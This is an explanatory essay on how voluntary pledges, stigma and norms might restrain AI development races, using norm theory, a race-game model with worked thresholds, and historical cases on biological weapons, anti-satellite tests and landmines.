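# Restraint without a treaty: unilateral pledges, stigma and non-binding norms in AI development

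## What a restraint norm is, and how one could spread

In November 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. No law or treaty required the delay, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no safety incident had prompted it, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

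Restraint of this sort is older than AI. Governments have given up weapons before any treaty forbade them, and biologists have stopped experiments that were legal. In such cases, the puzzle is why an actor holds back from something it could do and might profit from when no binding rule forbids it. How much this restraint matters beyond the actor depends on whether others follow, a question political scientists approach by studying norms.

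### Norms, stigma and mere inability

A *norm* is a shared expectation about how members of a group should act. Members uphold it by approving of those who follow it and disapproving of those who don't. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, define it as "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity", and argue that the sense of "ought" separates norms from other kinds of rule. If every AI company happened to release its models in spring, that would be a regularity. It would become a norm only if people thought worse of a company that released in autumn.

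People who break a norm tend to explain themselves, so a norm can be detected even when not everyone obeys it. Finnemore and Sikkink's example is the United States, which kept using land mines in South Korea in the 1990s and kept explaining why it had to. Without a norm against mines, it would have had nothing to explain. By the same test, an AI developer that publishes a long justification for training some system gives evidence that a norm against training it exists, even as the developer goes ahead.

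*Stigma* is disapproval that attaches to whoever does something and makes them lose standing, recruits, customers or allies. When no law enforces a norm, stigma is the closest thing to a penalty. A *taboo* is a norm so strong that most members of the group do not even consider the forbidden act. Taboos are hard to observe because nobody argues about them. Finnemore and Sikkink give the example of *International Organization*, the journal that published their article, which had printed only one piece on gender in its first fifty years. They doubt that the editors were rejecting such work and think it more likely that it did not occur to authors to submit any.

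*Unilateral restraint* means holding back without requiring rivals to do the same. *Conditional restraint* is a promise to hold back only if rivals do, or only while one is ahead. Either can take the form of a *moratorium*, a declared halt for a fixed time or until stated conditions are met. Such promises are usually non-binding, meaning that no court or treaty body can enforce them, whereas a treaty, statute or contract attaches legal consequences to a breach. *Formalization* is the step from a non-binding norm to a binding commitment. In *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain*, Sweijs and Romansky (2024) write that a social understanding of what is appropriate becomes a legal norm only when it is codified in law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, calls the company's measures voluntary and unilateral, and says he hopes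 to formalize them over time.

None of these words applies to an actor that lacks the means or the wish to do the thing. A start-up with forty chips does not exercise restraint by failing to train a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest capability of the day. The distinction is hard to apply because a company that is short of chips, or has a disappointing product, has every reason to describe the resulting delay as caution. Outsiders can sometimes check whether a company was able to proceed, but they usually have to take its word for why it didn't. The best available clue is what the actor gives up by holding back. A claim of restraint is more credible if the actor was visibly about to get something that its rivals still want.

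Sweijs and Romansky describe a related problem among states, which they call norm signalling. A government publicly endorses a norm and gains reputation or a place in the discussions, but does not change its conduct. The list of signatories is therefore better evidence of a norm's popularity than of its effect.

### The life cycle of a norm

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life cycle of a norm into three stages, with a tipping point between the first and the second. They drew mainly on cases from women's suffrage and the laws of war.

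In the *emergence* stage, people whom Finnemore and Sikkink call norm entrepreneurs try to persuade others that an accepted practice is wrong. Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker, was at the battle of Solferino in 1859 and later helped found what became the Red Cross. Finnemore and Sikkink credit him with the rule that armies treat medical staff and the wounded as neutrals. He had to argue against commanders who thought it proper to treat captured doctors as spoils of war. Norm entrepreneurs need an organisation to speak from, and sometimes they need to break the standards of good behaviour they are disputing, as suffragettes did when they broke windows and chained themselves to fences. Finnemore and Sikkink find it hard to explain such people's motives without empathy, altruism and belief in an idea, though they add that many act on a new understanding of their interests rather than against them.

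In the *cascade*, states adopt the norm faster and faster, many without any pressure from their own citizens. Finnemore and Sikkink find the usual metaphor of contagion too passive, because early adopters press other states to follow with praise, censure and sometimes sanctions. Those states give way because they want to belong, because their leaders want to think well of themselves, and because a government's standing abroad affects its standing at home.

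*Internalisation* is the last stage of the process, when people conform to a norm without thinking about it. A taboo is a norm that has reached this stage. Professions do much to instil norms this deeply. A doctor, for example, learns to put life before everything else long before joining a government committee, and brings that norm to the committee's work.

Finnemore and Sikkink conclude from the evidence that a norm rarely reaches the tipping point between emergence and cascade before a third of all states have adopted it. Women's suffrage took eighty-two years to get that far, from the Seneca Falls convention of 1848 to 1930, when twenty states, about a third of those then existing, had adopted it. Some forty-eight more followed in the next twenty years. Support for a ban on land mines grew faster. About sixty states, again roughly a third, supported a ban by May 1997, and Finnemore and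 Sikkink count 124 behind the treaty that December.

The one-third figure is less certain than it looks, because Finnemore and Sikkink derived it from campaigns that had already succeeded. They concede that nobody has a theory of why norms tip or can predict when one will. A count of adopters also ignores who they are, so Finnemore and Sikkink add the idea of a critical state, one without which the norm cannot achieve its purpose. France and Britain both produced land mines, so their support in mid-1997 counted for more than that of a country that had never owned any (the same point as the start-up with forty chips). Not every critical state has to join. The United States backed out of the mine ban, and the cascade continued.

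A norm against land mines helps even when some countries don't follow it. An American minefield in Korea did not undo the good of clearing one in Mozambique. But if the people who fear advanced AI are right, one developer that keeps going while all the others pause could cause the disaster they paused to avoid. A norm with 90% adherence may then provide much less than 90% of the safety of full adherence.

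Some norms also spread more easily than others. Finnemore and Sikkink collect several suggestions from the literature about why. Clear and specific rules do better than vague ones, and it helps to build on an older prohibition, as the ban on chemical weapons built on a much older one against poison. Norms against bodily harm to innocent people also spread well between countries, especially where the chain from cause to injury is short. Many of the people who campaigned against slavery and for women's votes also campaigned against drink, but that campaign never reached a tipping point. Richard Price, a scholar of the chemical weapons taboo, criticizes the claim about content. He holds that chemical weapons are no more terrible than other weapons and that their nature can't explain why states singled them out. If the suggestions are roughly right, a rule about the pace of AI training starts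 at a disadvantage, because the victims it would protect are hypothetical and the causal chain is long.

Sweijs and Romansky, writing about military AI a quarter-century later, keep the three stages but call the process non-linear. They add three conditions for a norm to take hold: key actors must find it compatible with their interests and values, outsiders must be able to tell whether members comply, and somebody must be able to enforce it. They also distinguish the norms that governments promote for states from the standards and protocols that companies and other private bodies set, which can also constrain conduct. Most restraint in AI development so far is of the private kind.

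### A tipping point in the laboratory

An experiment can show what happens with slightly fewer adopters, which historical cases cannot. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round the software paired the members of a group at random, showed both a picture of a face, and asked each to type a name for it. Each player gained ten cents if the two names matched and lost ten cents if they didn't (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018, *Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*). Players could not tell who their partner was. Nobody asked them to agree as a group, but every group soon settled on one name.

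Then a fixed number of the researchers' confederates in each group began typing a different name and never wavered. Centola and colleagues ran the groups in five pairs, with the committed minority below 25% of the group in one and at or above 25% in the other. Where the minority was below 25%, an average of only 6% of the ordinary players were using the new name at the end. In all five groups where it was 25% or more (the largest was 31%), a majority adopted the new name, and final uptake ranged from 72% to 100%. A minority of 25% was enough to succeed while one of 21% failed, and in one pair the successful minority had just one more person than the unsuccessful one.

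These results fit a simple model in which each player remembers about the last twelve names that others used and picks the most frequent. In a large simulated population of such players, the old name holds for a very long time if the committed minority is below about 24%, and collapses if it is above. Centola and colleagues say that 25% is not a universal constant. The threshold depends on memory, among other things, and players who remembered the last hundred encounters would need a minority of about 40% to move them. Earlier theory had put the threshold as low as 10%, and observers of women in corporate leadership had put it at 30% or more.

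Because of how the experiment was designed, its figure does not show that a quarter of AI companies could win over the rest.

The players gained by doing what others did, but a company in a race may gain most by continuing when its rivals pause, because their pause increases the reward for continuing. The two names were also equally good, whereas a company deciding whether to train a bigger model usually has a strong preference. Centola and colleagues did simulate players who valued the old convention twice as highly as the new one, and a committed minority could still overturn it, but even those players earned nothing unless they matched each other.

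Group size matters as well. In a group of twenty, five people make a quarter, and no single player decides the outcome. With four or five leading companies, one company is a fifth or a quarter of the group, and its rivals know it by name, watch it and bargain with it. Finally, the confederates held out because the researchers had told them to, whereas a company that holds out is at a disadvantage every week, and its competitors know that.

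The experiment may fit the people who work in AI better than the companies that employ them. There are many researchers and engineers, they move between employers, and they care what their peers think. Amodei describes something similar, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he writes, the other companies "become much more interested" in the practice. This is his account of his own company's influence, and he gives no figures. But it is plausible that a rival would be more likely to adopt a practice if declining meant losing recruits.

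### An illustration: two rivals and a price on racing

A simple game illustrates how much effect such a change could have. The numbers are made up to keep the arithmetic easy.

Two equally capable rivals each choose to race or to pause. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing is worth 0. If both pause, or both race, each has an even chance of winning; if only one races, it wins. Each racer adds an independent 15% risk of a catastrophe, which costs both sides an amount C. A value of 2 for C means that the catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good. One side's expected payoffs are then:

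| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.5 | −0.15C |
| Race | 0.85 − 0.15C | 0.36 − 0.28C |

The bottom right cell comes from multiplying the two chances of safety, 0.85 × 0.85, which gives about 0.72. The risk of catastrophe is therefore about 28%, and the expected prize is half of 0.72, or about 0.36.

Pausing is the better reply to a pausing rival when 0.5 exceeds 0.85 − 0.15C, which requires C to be above about 2.33. If the rival races, C must be above about 2.83. The pauser then loses for certain and still faces the 15% risk that the rival creates, so its own pause reduces the total risk by less.

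Below 2.33 the rivals are in a *prisoner's dilemma*: each does better by racing whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had paused. Between 2.33 and 2.83 they are in an *assurance game* (also called a stag hunt), where each wants to pause if the other pauses and race if the other races. Above 2.83 they are in a *harmony game*, where each pauses whatever the other does.

Self-interest alone justifies unilateral restraint only in the harmony game. Conditional restraint suits the assurance game, where both sides would want to keep a promise to pause if the other pauses, provided they believe each other. At C = 2.5, each side needs to be at least 63% confident that the other will pause. In the prisoner's dilemma, no amount of confidence helps, because each side does better by continuing even if it is certain that the other has paused.

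Every racer now faces a stigma penalty of 0.1, a tenth of the value of winning. The penalty might represent recruits who go elsewhere, customers who leave, or allies who become less supportive.

| | No stigma | Stigma cost of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | C below 2.33 | C below 1.67 |
| Assurance game | C from 2.33 to 2.83 | C from 1.67 to 2.05 |
| Harmony | C above 2.83 | C above 2.05 |

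Rivals who put C at 2.5 no longer need to trust each other to pause. Those who put it at 2 move from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game, in which each needs only 11% confidence that the other will pause. Those who put it at 1 keep racing. So a modest stigma has a large effect on actors who are already fairly worried and doesn't change the conduct of those who aren't. A large stigma, of a little over 0.36, would make pausing the better choice even for a company that expects no harm from a catastrophe.

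This argument depends mostly on two assumptions. The first is that stigma falls equally on every racer. Disapproval may well fade when everyone is racing, and if only a lone racer suffers it, the upper threshold stays at 2.83 while the lower one still drops to 1.67. Stigma then widens the range in which trust decides the outcome, without making trust unnecessary.

The result also depends on the assumed 15% risk per racer. Anyone who takes human extinction seriously would put C far above 3, and on these numbers would pause. People who race presumably don't believe the risk is 15%. At 1% per racer, C would have to exceed about 49 for pausing to be the better response to a rival who pauses, or 39 with the stigma cost. An argument about the size of the risk can therefore change the outcome much more than a stigma cost of a tenth of the prize.

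### Four strategic worlds

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (May 2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues built a fuller version of this game to rebut the claim that a moratorium is always against a state's self-interest. The players are two states, and the prize is artificial superintelligence, a system that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant domains. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors list an affiliation with the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a prohibition on superintelligence. Readers can still check the algebra, and the threshold formulas follow from the assumptions.

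The model has four variables:

- the capability gap, Δ, which is the lead of the frontrunner over the laggard;
- the winner's advantage, W, from 0 (losing safely is as good as winning) to 1 (winner takes all);
- the cost of an uncontrolled system, C, relative to a safe win worth 1;
- technological uncertainty, σ, which weakens the link between having the lead and winning.

As in the illustration, a state either pauses or races at a 15% risk. The difference is that only the winner's choice creates the risk. If a racing state loses to a pausing one, no catastrophe follows. Pausing also no longer means certain defeat, because racing merely improves the odds. When both sides act alike, the frontrunner wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). For a state whose own chance in that situation is P, with B = 0.15/σ as the boost from racing, the thresholds are:

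- against a pausing rival, pause if C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1;
- against a racing rival, pause if C ≥ (0.85W / 0.15) × (e^B − 1) × (1 − P) − 1.

Different combinations of these thresholds produce four "worlds". In *Safe Harmony* both states pause. In *Preemption* both race, even if they know it will probably end badly. In *Trust* both would prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race, but each fears pausing alone. These three worlds correspond closely to the harmony, prisoner's dilemma and assurance game above, although Preemption also includes some races that are not strictly prisoner's dilemmas. The fourth world, *Subversion*, requires unequal players. The frontrunner pauses, and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

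The formulas give these values for equal rivals. The last row adds the stigma cost of 0.1, which is not part of Roussel and colleagues' model.

| Equal rivals | Preemption below | Safe Harmony above |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | C = 1.6 | C = 8.9 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | C = 0.8 | C = 2.2 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | C = 0.8 | C = 5.9 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.1, with stigma | C = 0.8 | C = 5.2 |

Between the values in the two columns, the outcome depends on trust, and in the first row that range is much wider than the narrow band in the illustration because of the rule about the winner. If the rival is racing anyway, a state that drops out cuts the total risk only from 15% to about 12%, while its own chance of winning falls from 50% to 18%. Very few states would accept that. A small winner's advantage and uncertainty both make restraint easier. With these values, a stigma cost of a tenth of the prize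 moves the lower threshold about as much as cutting the winner's advantage by three tenths.

Subversion matters most for unilateral restraint because it is the world in which the leader pauses alone. For example, a frontrunner with Δ = 0.2 (and W = 1, σ = 0.1) has an 88% chance of winning when both sides act alike. If C lies between about 1.4 and 3.6, the frontrunner pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard races, which raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38%.

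Aditya Sinha, a public policy writer, applied this to Amodei in a column for The New Indian Express. He called an earlier essay of Amodei's, from September 2026, a Subversion document, because it assumes that China will not stop and proposes to shut the window with export controls on chips. Sinha objected that in the model, Subversion ends when the laggard comes to fear catastrophe more, not when it runs short of chips. He is right, and the formulas add a further objection to export controls. With a wider gap, the laggard would have to fear catastrophe even more before it paused, because a state that will probably lose has little reason to worry about what happens if it wins. But a wider gap also makes the laggard's sprint much less likely to succeed. At Δ = 0.5 the laggard still races, but its chance of winning by doing so falls to about 3%, and the risk of catastrophe falls with it, to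 under half a percent.

Sinha also wrongly describes the 15% as a survey median. Roussel and colleagues chose it themselves, after noting that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5% and that between 38% and 51% of researchers in a large survey gave at least a 10% chance to comparably grave outcomes. They also assumed the values of C and W. They argue that the perceived cost is rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the founding of government AI safety institutes. These are signs of concern, but we can't tell from them whether a government's C has passed 1.6, or whether the government has a number in mind at all.

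Roussel and colleagues present the uncertainty variable, σ, as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their equations the two sides' chances of winning always add up to 1, so somebody always builds it. σ actually measures how far luck can overturn a lead. A state that thought the project might fail for everyone would face a different calculation.

Roussel and colleagues list several other simplifications. The game is played once, although real rivals watch each other for years and can respond to each other's moves. It has two players, and the team expects that adding more would reduce the range of conditions under which a moratorium is rational. Each state is a single actor, with no elections and no domestic companies pushing for a different policy.

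The equations also leave out verification, and Roussel and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the lack of it could make a mutual moratorium impracticable. The omission matters most in the world of Trust, where a state wants to pause only if its rival has. Sinha points out that a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks exactly the same from outside as one where an AI is answering questions about recipes.

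## Biological weapons and anti-satellite tests: two unilateral pledges by the United States

The United States has twice given up a weapon, or a way of testing one, without requiring anything of its rivals. President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and the Biden administration renounced one kind of anti-satellite missile test in April 2022. A treaty followed Nixon's pledge, but the Soviet Union secretly violated it for years. There is still no treaty against the anti-satellite tests, although they would be very hard to hide.

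### The review of 1969

In early 1969 the United States had biological weapons laboratories at Fort Detrick in Maryland, a production plant at Pine Bluff in Arkansas, and stocks of agents for use against people and crops. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but not their possession, and the United States had never ratified it.

Melvin Laird, Nixon's secretary of defense, asked for a review in April because he expected public criticism of the programmes to grow, according to declassified papers collected in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001). Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, ordered the review in May, and the National Security Council staff had a summary ready by October.

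The staff found little use for the weapons. Germs are cheap and very toxic, but nobody can reliably predict or confine their effects. A country might not realize for days that it was under attack, and might never learn who was responsible. If it then retaliated with germs, the enemy would probably fall ill too late for the retaliation to achieve any military objective. In an all-out war with the Soviet Union, nuclear weapons would already have killed the people germs were meant to kill. The staff set out four options: keep everything, keep only agents that incapacitate, keep only research for both offence and defence, or keep only research for defence. Every agency except the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who lead the armed forces, preferred the last.

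Even the Joint Chiefs did not fight very hard to keep the biological weapons programme. According to the minutes of the council's meeting on 18 November, reprinted in *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (Mauroni, 2014), their chairman, General Earle Wheeler, argued that the programme cost only $7 million a year for agents and delivery systems and that nobody could verify what an enemy had. He said Pine Bluff could start production within 30 days, but would need two or three years to reopen if it closed. Later in the meeting he conceded that the military felt less strongly about biological weapons than about chemical ones, and would like a minimal defensive research programme.

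A week later Nixon renounced biological weapons of every kind, limited research to defence, and told Laird to propose how to dispose of the stocks. He did not make this conditional on Soviet action, and American intelligence knew very little about the Soviet programme. In the previous section's terms, this was close to a harmony game for the United States. It had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, so it could give up biological weapons whatever Moscow did.

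Nixon's pledge on biological weapons left open the question of toxins, which are poisons that living things produce, such as botulinum toxin. Because toxins, unlike germs, do not multiply in the body, officials could classify them as chemicals and keep them. The American stock included 23,000 cartridges of botulinum toxin and a few hundred pounds of an incapacitating toxin. The Joint Chiefs wanted to reserve the right to make toxins by any method, while the Defense Department favoured research into making them synthetically, which the United States could not yet do. In February 1970 Nixon gave up toxin weapons too, however they were made. This replaced a disputed definition with a bright line, a limit so clear that anyone can tell whether somebody has crossed it.

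The United States then destroyed its stocks, which included 220 pounds of anthrax. Laird planned to cut the research budget from about $20 million a year to $10 million and to transfer the Fort Detrick laboratories and the Pine Bluff plant to the health department. Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, urged the White House to publicize the destruction so that the world would keep believing in the new policy.

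### Why Nixon did it

Low military value is the reason with the most support in the records, but it does not explain the timing, since the weapons had been no more useful under Nixon's predecessor, Lyndon Johnson.

Public opinion had changed, and most of the anger was about chemicals. In 1968 thousands of sheep had died near an army test site in Utah after a nerve agent trial. American forces were using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and the army had been dumping old chemical munitions at sea. According to Wampler, the administration felt an urgent need to respond. H.R. Haldeman, Nixon's chief of staff, recorded in his diary that the president wanted his staff to know that Johnson could not have achieved this, and thought it gave the liberals among them something to think about.

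Laird saw a further advantage in separating biological weapons from chemical ones. He told the November meeting that the country needed to do this because people who opposed biological weapons also opposed chemical ones, and it was on the verge of losing its chemical capability. The first item of Nixon's formal decision, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, retired the term "chemical and biological warfare". The United States kept a chemical arsenal of about 30,000 tons, though Laird wanted to destroy the mustard gas, which made up a little under half. Wheeler measured the biological stockpile in pounds, but he must have left out the crop diseases, since the army had been replacing 16 tons of wheat rust a year.

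Stigma changed policy in 1969. It applied to both chemical and biological weapons, but the government gave up biological weapons, which it valued less. Laird, at least, wanted this partly to protect the chemical arsenal.

Accounts of the decision often add a third reason, the fear of cheap proliferation, but the records give it less support. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who sent Kissinger studies of the subject, was among those who argued, with good reason, that a country with nuclear weapons has little to gain from showing poorer countries that germs are an affordable way to kill a city. The staff did note that almost any industrial country could make biological agents. But Kissinger's options paper, which Mauroni also reprints, gives four other arguments for keeping only a research programme: nuclear weapons already deter a biological attack, the effects of germs are uncertain,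 using them first would risk escalation and break international law as most nations saw it, and research would guard against surprise. The paper's list does not include the argument that American restraint would discourage imitators.

### The treaty and the Soviet programme

Britain had proposed a treaty against biological weapons before Nixon's decision, and had submitted a full draft to the disarmament conference in Geneva in the summer of 1969. The Soviet Union insisted on a single ban covering both chemical and biological weapons until March 1971, when it agreed to treat biological weapons separately. The two superpowers then settled on a text within months, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972.

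Nixon sent the Biological Weapons Convention to the Senate that August (Byron, 2012, *The Biological Weapons Convention Yet Another Nixon Legacy*). According to the State Department Office of the Historian's *Preface*, his announcement was meant to help win Senate approval of both the Convention and the Geneva Protocol, but the Senate ratified neither during his first term. Senators disagreed with the administration about whether the Protocol covered tear gas and herbicides, and the dispute delayed the Convention as well. The Senate approved both in December 1974, under President Gerald Ford, and the Convention entered into force in March 1975.

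The Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological agents in types and quantities that peaceful purposes cannot justify. A breach therefore depends on intent, since the same strain of anthrax, grown in the same tank, can be used for a vaccine or a weapon. The Convention also created no inspectors or organisation to monitor compliance. A country that suspects another can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Kissinger's paper had noted in 1969 that the British draft lacked on-site inspection, and governments have never added it. In July 2001 George W. Bush's administration rejected a protocol that would have added monitoring, partly because it doubted that anyone could verify compliance and partly to protect commercial secrets.

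The Soviet Union signed the Convention in 1972 as one of its three depositary governments, then expanded its weapons programme. Within about two years it had set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that did some pharmaceutical work but also developed weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 a military plant in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores into the air, killing more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and American diplomats could not prove otherwise. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

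The United States did not fully comply either. In 1975 a Senate committee discovered that the Central Intelligence Agency had kept a small store of agents, including 100 grams of anthrax, in defiance of Nixon's order. Wampler thinks such revelations were probably an important motive for the Soviet programme. Moscow had created Biopreparat before the committee held its hearings, though the revelations may have helped to sustain the programme. A simpler explanation is that Soviet officials never believed Nixon. They could not inspect American laboratories, and his exemption for defensive research allowed work that looked exactly like preparation for an attack.

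By Finnemore and Sikkink's test, the story about the meat is evidence that a norm existed despite the violation. But the norm had much more effect on what the Soviet government was willing to admit than on what it was willing to do.

### Cause, or removal of an obstacle?

Nixon's pledge did not start the treaty process, since a British draft already existed, but it did make it possible for the United States to join. National Security Council staff wrote that limiting research to defence was the only option under which Washington could support the British draft. The Soviet Union held out for another sixteen months, then accepted a treaty it could break without much risk of exposure. Its signature is therefore poor evidence that the American example had persuaded it.

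The pledge may also have weakened the treaty, because a country that has already disarmed has nothing left to trade for inspections. Officials understood this in 1969, and the options paper includes the objection that scrapping chemical weapons unilaterally would give away a valuable bargaining chip. It has no such objection for biological weapons, presumably because nobody thought they were worth much in negotiations.

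Chemical weapons are the natural comparison. The United States kept them, resumed production under Ronald Reagan, and gave up its offensive programme under George H.W. Bush in anticipation of a treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, has inspectors and an organisation that employs them, but it took two decades longer than the biological treaty. The Soviet Union nearly always refused foreign inspectors in the early 1970s, and by 1993 it no longer existed, so the better treaty may owe more to the end of the Cold War than to American bargaining. If Nixon had held out for inspections, there would probably have been no biological treaty for many years.

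### The anti-satellite pledge

A direct-ascent anti-satellite missile flies straight at a satellite from the ground, a ship or an aircraft. Only four countries have destroyed satellites in tests of these missiles: the United States, Russia (and before it the Soviet Union), China and India. Russia did so in November 2021, and the White House cited that test five months later when it announced a commitment not to conduct destructive tests, according to Patton (2022), in *Ban on Destructive ASAT Tests Announced by U.S.*

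On 18 April 2022 the United States pledged not to conduct "destructive, direct-ascent anti-satellite (ASAT) missile testing". The pledge covers only tests that are both destructive and direct-ascent. Carnegie Endowment (2022) pointed out that the United States can still fire such a missile at a simulated target in space, which practises most of the same skills and leaves no debris. Russia had tested in this way until November 2021. The pledge also does not mention possessing these missiles or using them in war.

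The anti-satellite pledge required the United States to give up very little. The country had not destroyed a satellite since 2008, when it used a missile defence interceptor, and it has not stated an intention to field a dedicated weapon for that purpose since the Cold War. In SatNews' *Secure World Foundation Applauds U.S. Government Policy Regarding ASAT Testing* (2022), Secure World Foundation, a nonprofit that works on the sustainable use of space, welcomed the announcement as confirming what had been implicit policy since 2008. The Department of Defense strongly supported the pledge, which is unusual for a limit on weapons. The American armed forces depend on satellites, so they have a strong reason to want less debris in orbit.

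Debris also makes a breach visible. China's test of January 2007 created more than 3,500 pieces large enough to track, and over 2,500 of them were still in orbit 18 years later, according to Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium*. Several governments and some companies track such objects with radar and telescopes. They can detect that a satellite has broken up and calculate from the fragments' orbits when the collision happened, without sending inspectors into anyone's territory. The country responsible cannot remove the debris, which threatens its own satellites as well as everyone else's.

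The drafters achieved this by limiting the pledge to exclude acts that are hard to see, such as jamming a satellite, blinding it with a laser, or practising a missile strike on an empty point in space.

### Who followed, and why there is no treaty

Canada was the first to make the same commitment, in May 2022. New Zealand, Germany, Japan, Britain and South Korea had followed by early October, according to the Arms Control Association's *Seven Countries Join ASAT Test Ban* (2022). All 27 members of the European Union made the commitment together in August 2023. Later that year, the Stimson Center's *Shifting Out of Neutral* counted 34 countries besides the United States. The Secure World Foundation's count was 37 in about 2025.

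The number of countries making the pledge had therefore nearly stopped growing. Thirty-eight countries are about a fifth of the members of the United Nations, well short of the third that Finnemore and Sikkink associate with a norm cascade. More importantly, the United States is the only one of the 38 that has destroyed a satellite with a missile. For countries such as Ireland and New Zealand, the pledge reflects inability more than restraint. Such pledges may still do some good by making the next test more embarrassing for the country that conducts it.

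In December 2022 the United Nations General Assembly voted 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions, to call on all states to make the commitment. Russia and China voted against, and India abstained. The resolution has no legal force, and most of the countries that voted for it have still not made the commitment. Some of these votes fit Sweijs and Romansky's idea of norm signalling well, though a country with no missiles may simply have seen no point in a separate promise. Secure World Foundation's *Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Tests* (2023) also found that developing countries lacked the technical and legal expertise to understand what the tests do and what a commitment would imply.

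The same study found supporters and opponents citing the same features of the resolution. Its narrowness appealed to governments that wanted one clear rule and annoyed those that wanted limits on space weapons generally. Supporters argued that earlier tests showed why a rule was necessary, while opponents argued that the country proposing it had already learned what it needed from such tests. Governments also disagreed about whether a voluntary norm is a step towards a treaty or a substitute for one.

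That last disagreement is the main reason no treaty has followed. Russia and China have long promoted a treaty against placing weapons in space, which the United States opposed for years without offering an alternative, according to the Stimson Center. One difficulty is defining a space weapon, since almost any satellite that can manoeuvre could ram another. Washington and its allies later began to propose rules about behaviour instead. A rule against tests that create debris avoids the problem of definition. It also places no limits on American missile defences or satellites, which is presumably why Moscow and Beijing do not think it is enough. The European Union's members call their commitment a first step towards a legally binding one, according to European Spaceflight's *EU Member States Commit to Not Test Direct-Ascent ASAT Systems*, but a binding rule without Russia, China and India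 would cover almost none of the countries that have conducted a test.

Aerospace companies, which own some of the satellites that debris from these tests could hit, have also backed the norm. In November 2023, twenty-six of them, including the satellite operator Planet, signed a statement supporting an end to destructive tests, Space.com reported in *26 aerospace companies sign statement against destructive anti-satellite tests*.

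The administration in office in 2026 did not make the pledge. The pledge has no expiry date, and because it is a statement of policy, a president could withdraw it with another statement.

### Cost, visibility and who stayed out

The United States gave up little of military value in either pledge, which helps explain why it made them. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, reviews the history of arms control and concludes that military value matters more than anything else in whether states want to limit a weapon. Nixon still gave up more than Biden did. He destroyed weapons, and Wheeler estimated that a successor would have needed two or three years to resume production, whereas the 2022 pledge did not involve destroying anything. We can learn little from either case about whether a government would give up something it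 badly wanted, and a developer that believes advanced AI will decide who leads the world economy is in a very different position from a military giving up weapons it had little use for.

A breach of Nixon's biological weapons pledge was easy to hide because the pledge concerned possession and purpose, which depend on what is inside buildings and what people plan to do. Biden's anti-satellite pledge concerned an explosion that anyone with a good radar can detect, so a breach was almost impossible to hide. There is a trade-off between how comprehensive a pledge is and how easy it is to check, and these two sat near opposite ends. The anti-satellite pledge is safer to rely on, but it would not stop a country from building a large arsenal of missiles.

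Nearly every country eventually joined the Biological Weapons Convention, and the Soviet Union, its worst known violator, was among the first to sign. Russia and China have openly refused the anti-satellite pledge. Their refusal is a failure for the norm, but other governments at least know their position. In 1975 the United States had a signed treaty but did not know how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was. It could tolerate the mistake because nuclear weapons protected it in any case.

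## Landmines and nuclear weapons: how stigma works on states

The government that made the 1969 and 2022 pledges could do without what it gave up. By contrast, charities and doctors began the campaign to ban landmines, which armies had issued for decades. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and most have never pledged not to use them first, yet no one has exploded one in war since August 1945.

### How campaigners made mines shameful

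An antipersonnel mine explodes when anyone, soldier or child, steps on it or comes near, and it can do so decades after the war has ended. Six organisations founded a campaign to ban these mines in October 1992, according to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025). They included Human Rights Watch, an American veterans' foundation, and groups that cleared mines or treated mine victims. Their staff had seen the injuries and could describe them to ministers who had thought of mines as a cheap way to protect a perimeter.

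The founders of the campaign against landmines asked for a total ban. A 1980 convention already restricted where and how armies could lay mines, but to prove a breach, critics had to know what the army had intended and whether it had kept a map of the mines. Under a total ban, any mine is a breach. The demand was also easy to explain to the public, which is one reason campaigners against superintelligence now ask for a prohibition too.

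*Reversing the Gun Sights* (Price 1998) argues that campaigners against landmines taught governments what their own security interests were. This is a stronger claim than that they lobbied well, because scholars had usually assumed that states work out such interests for themselves. In Price's account, the campaigners linked mines to older rules against indiscriminate weapons and reversed the burden of proof, so that governments had to show why they needed mines.

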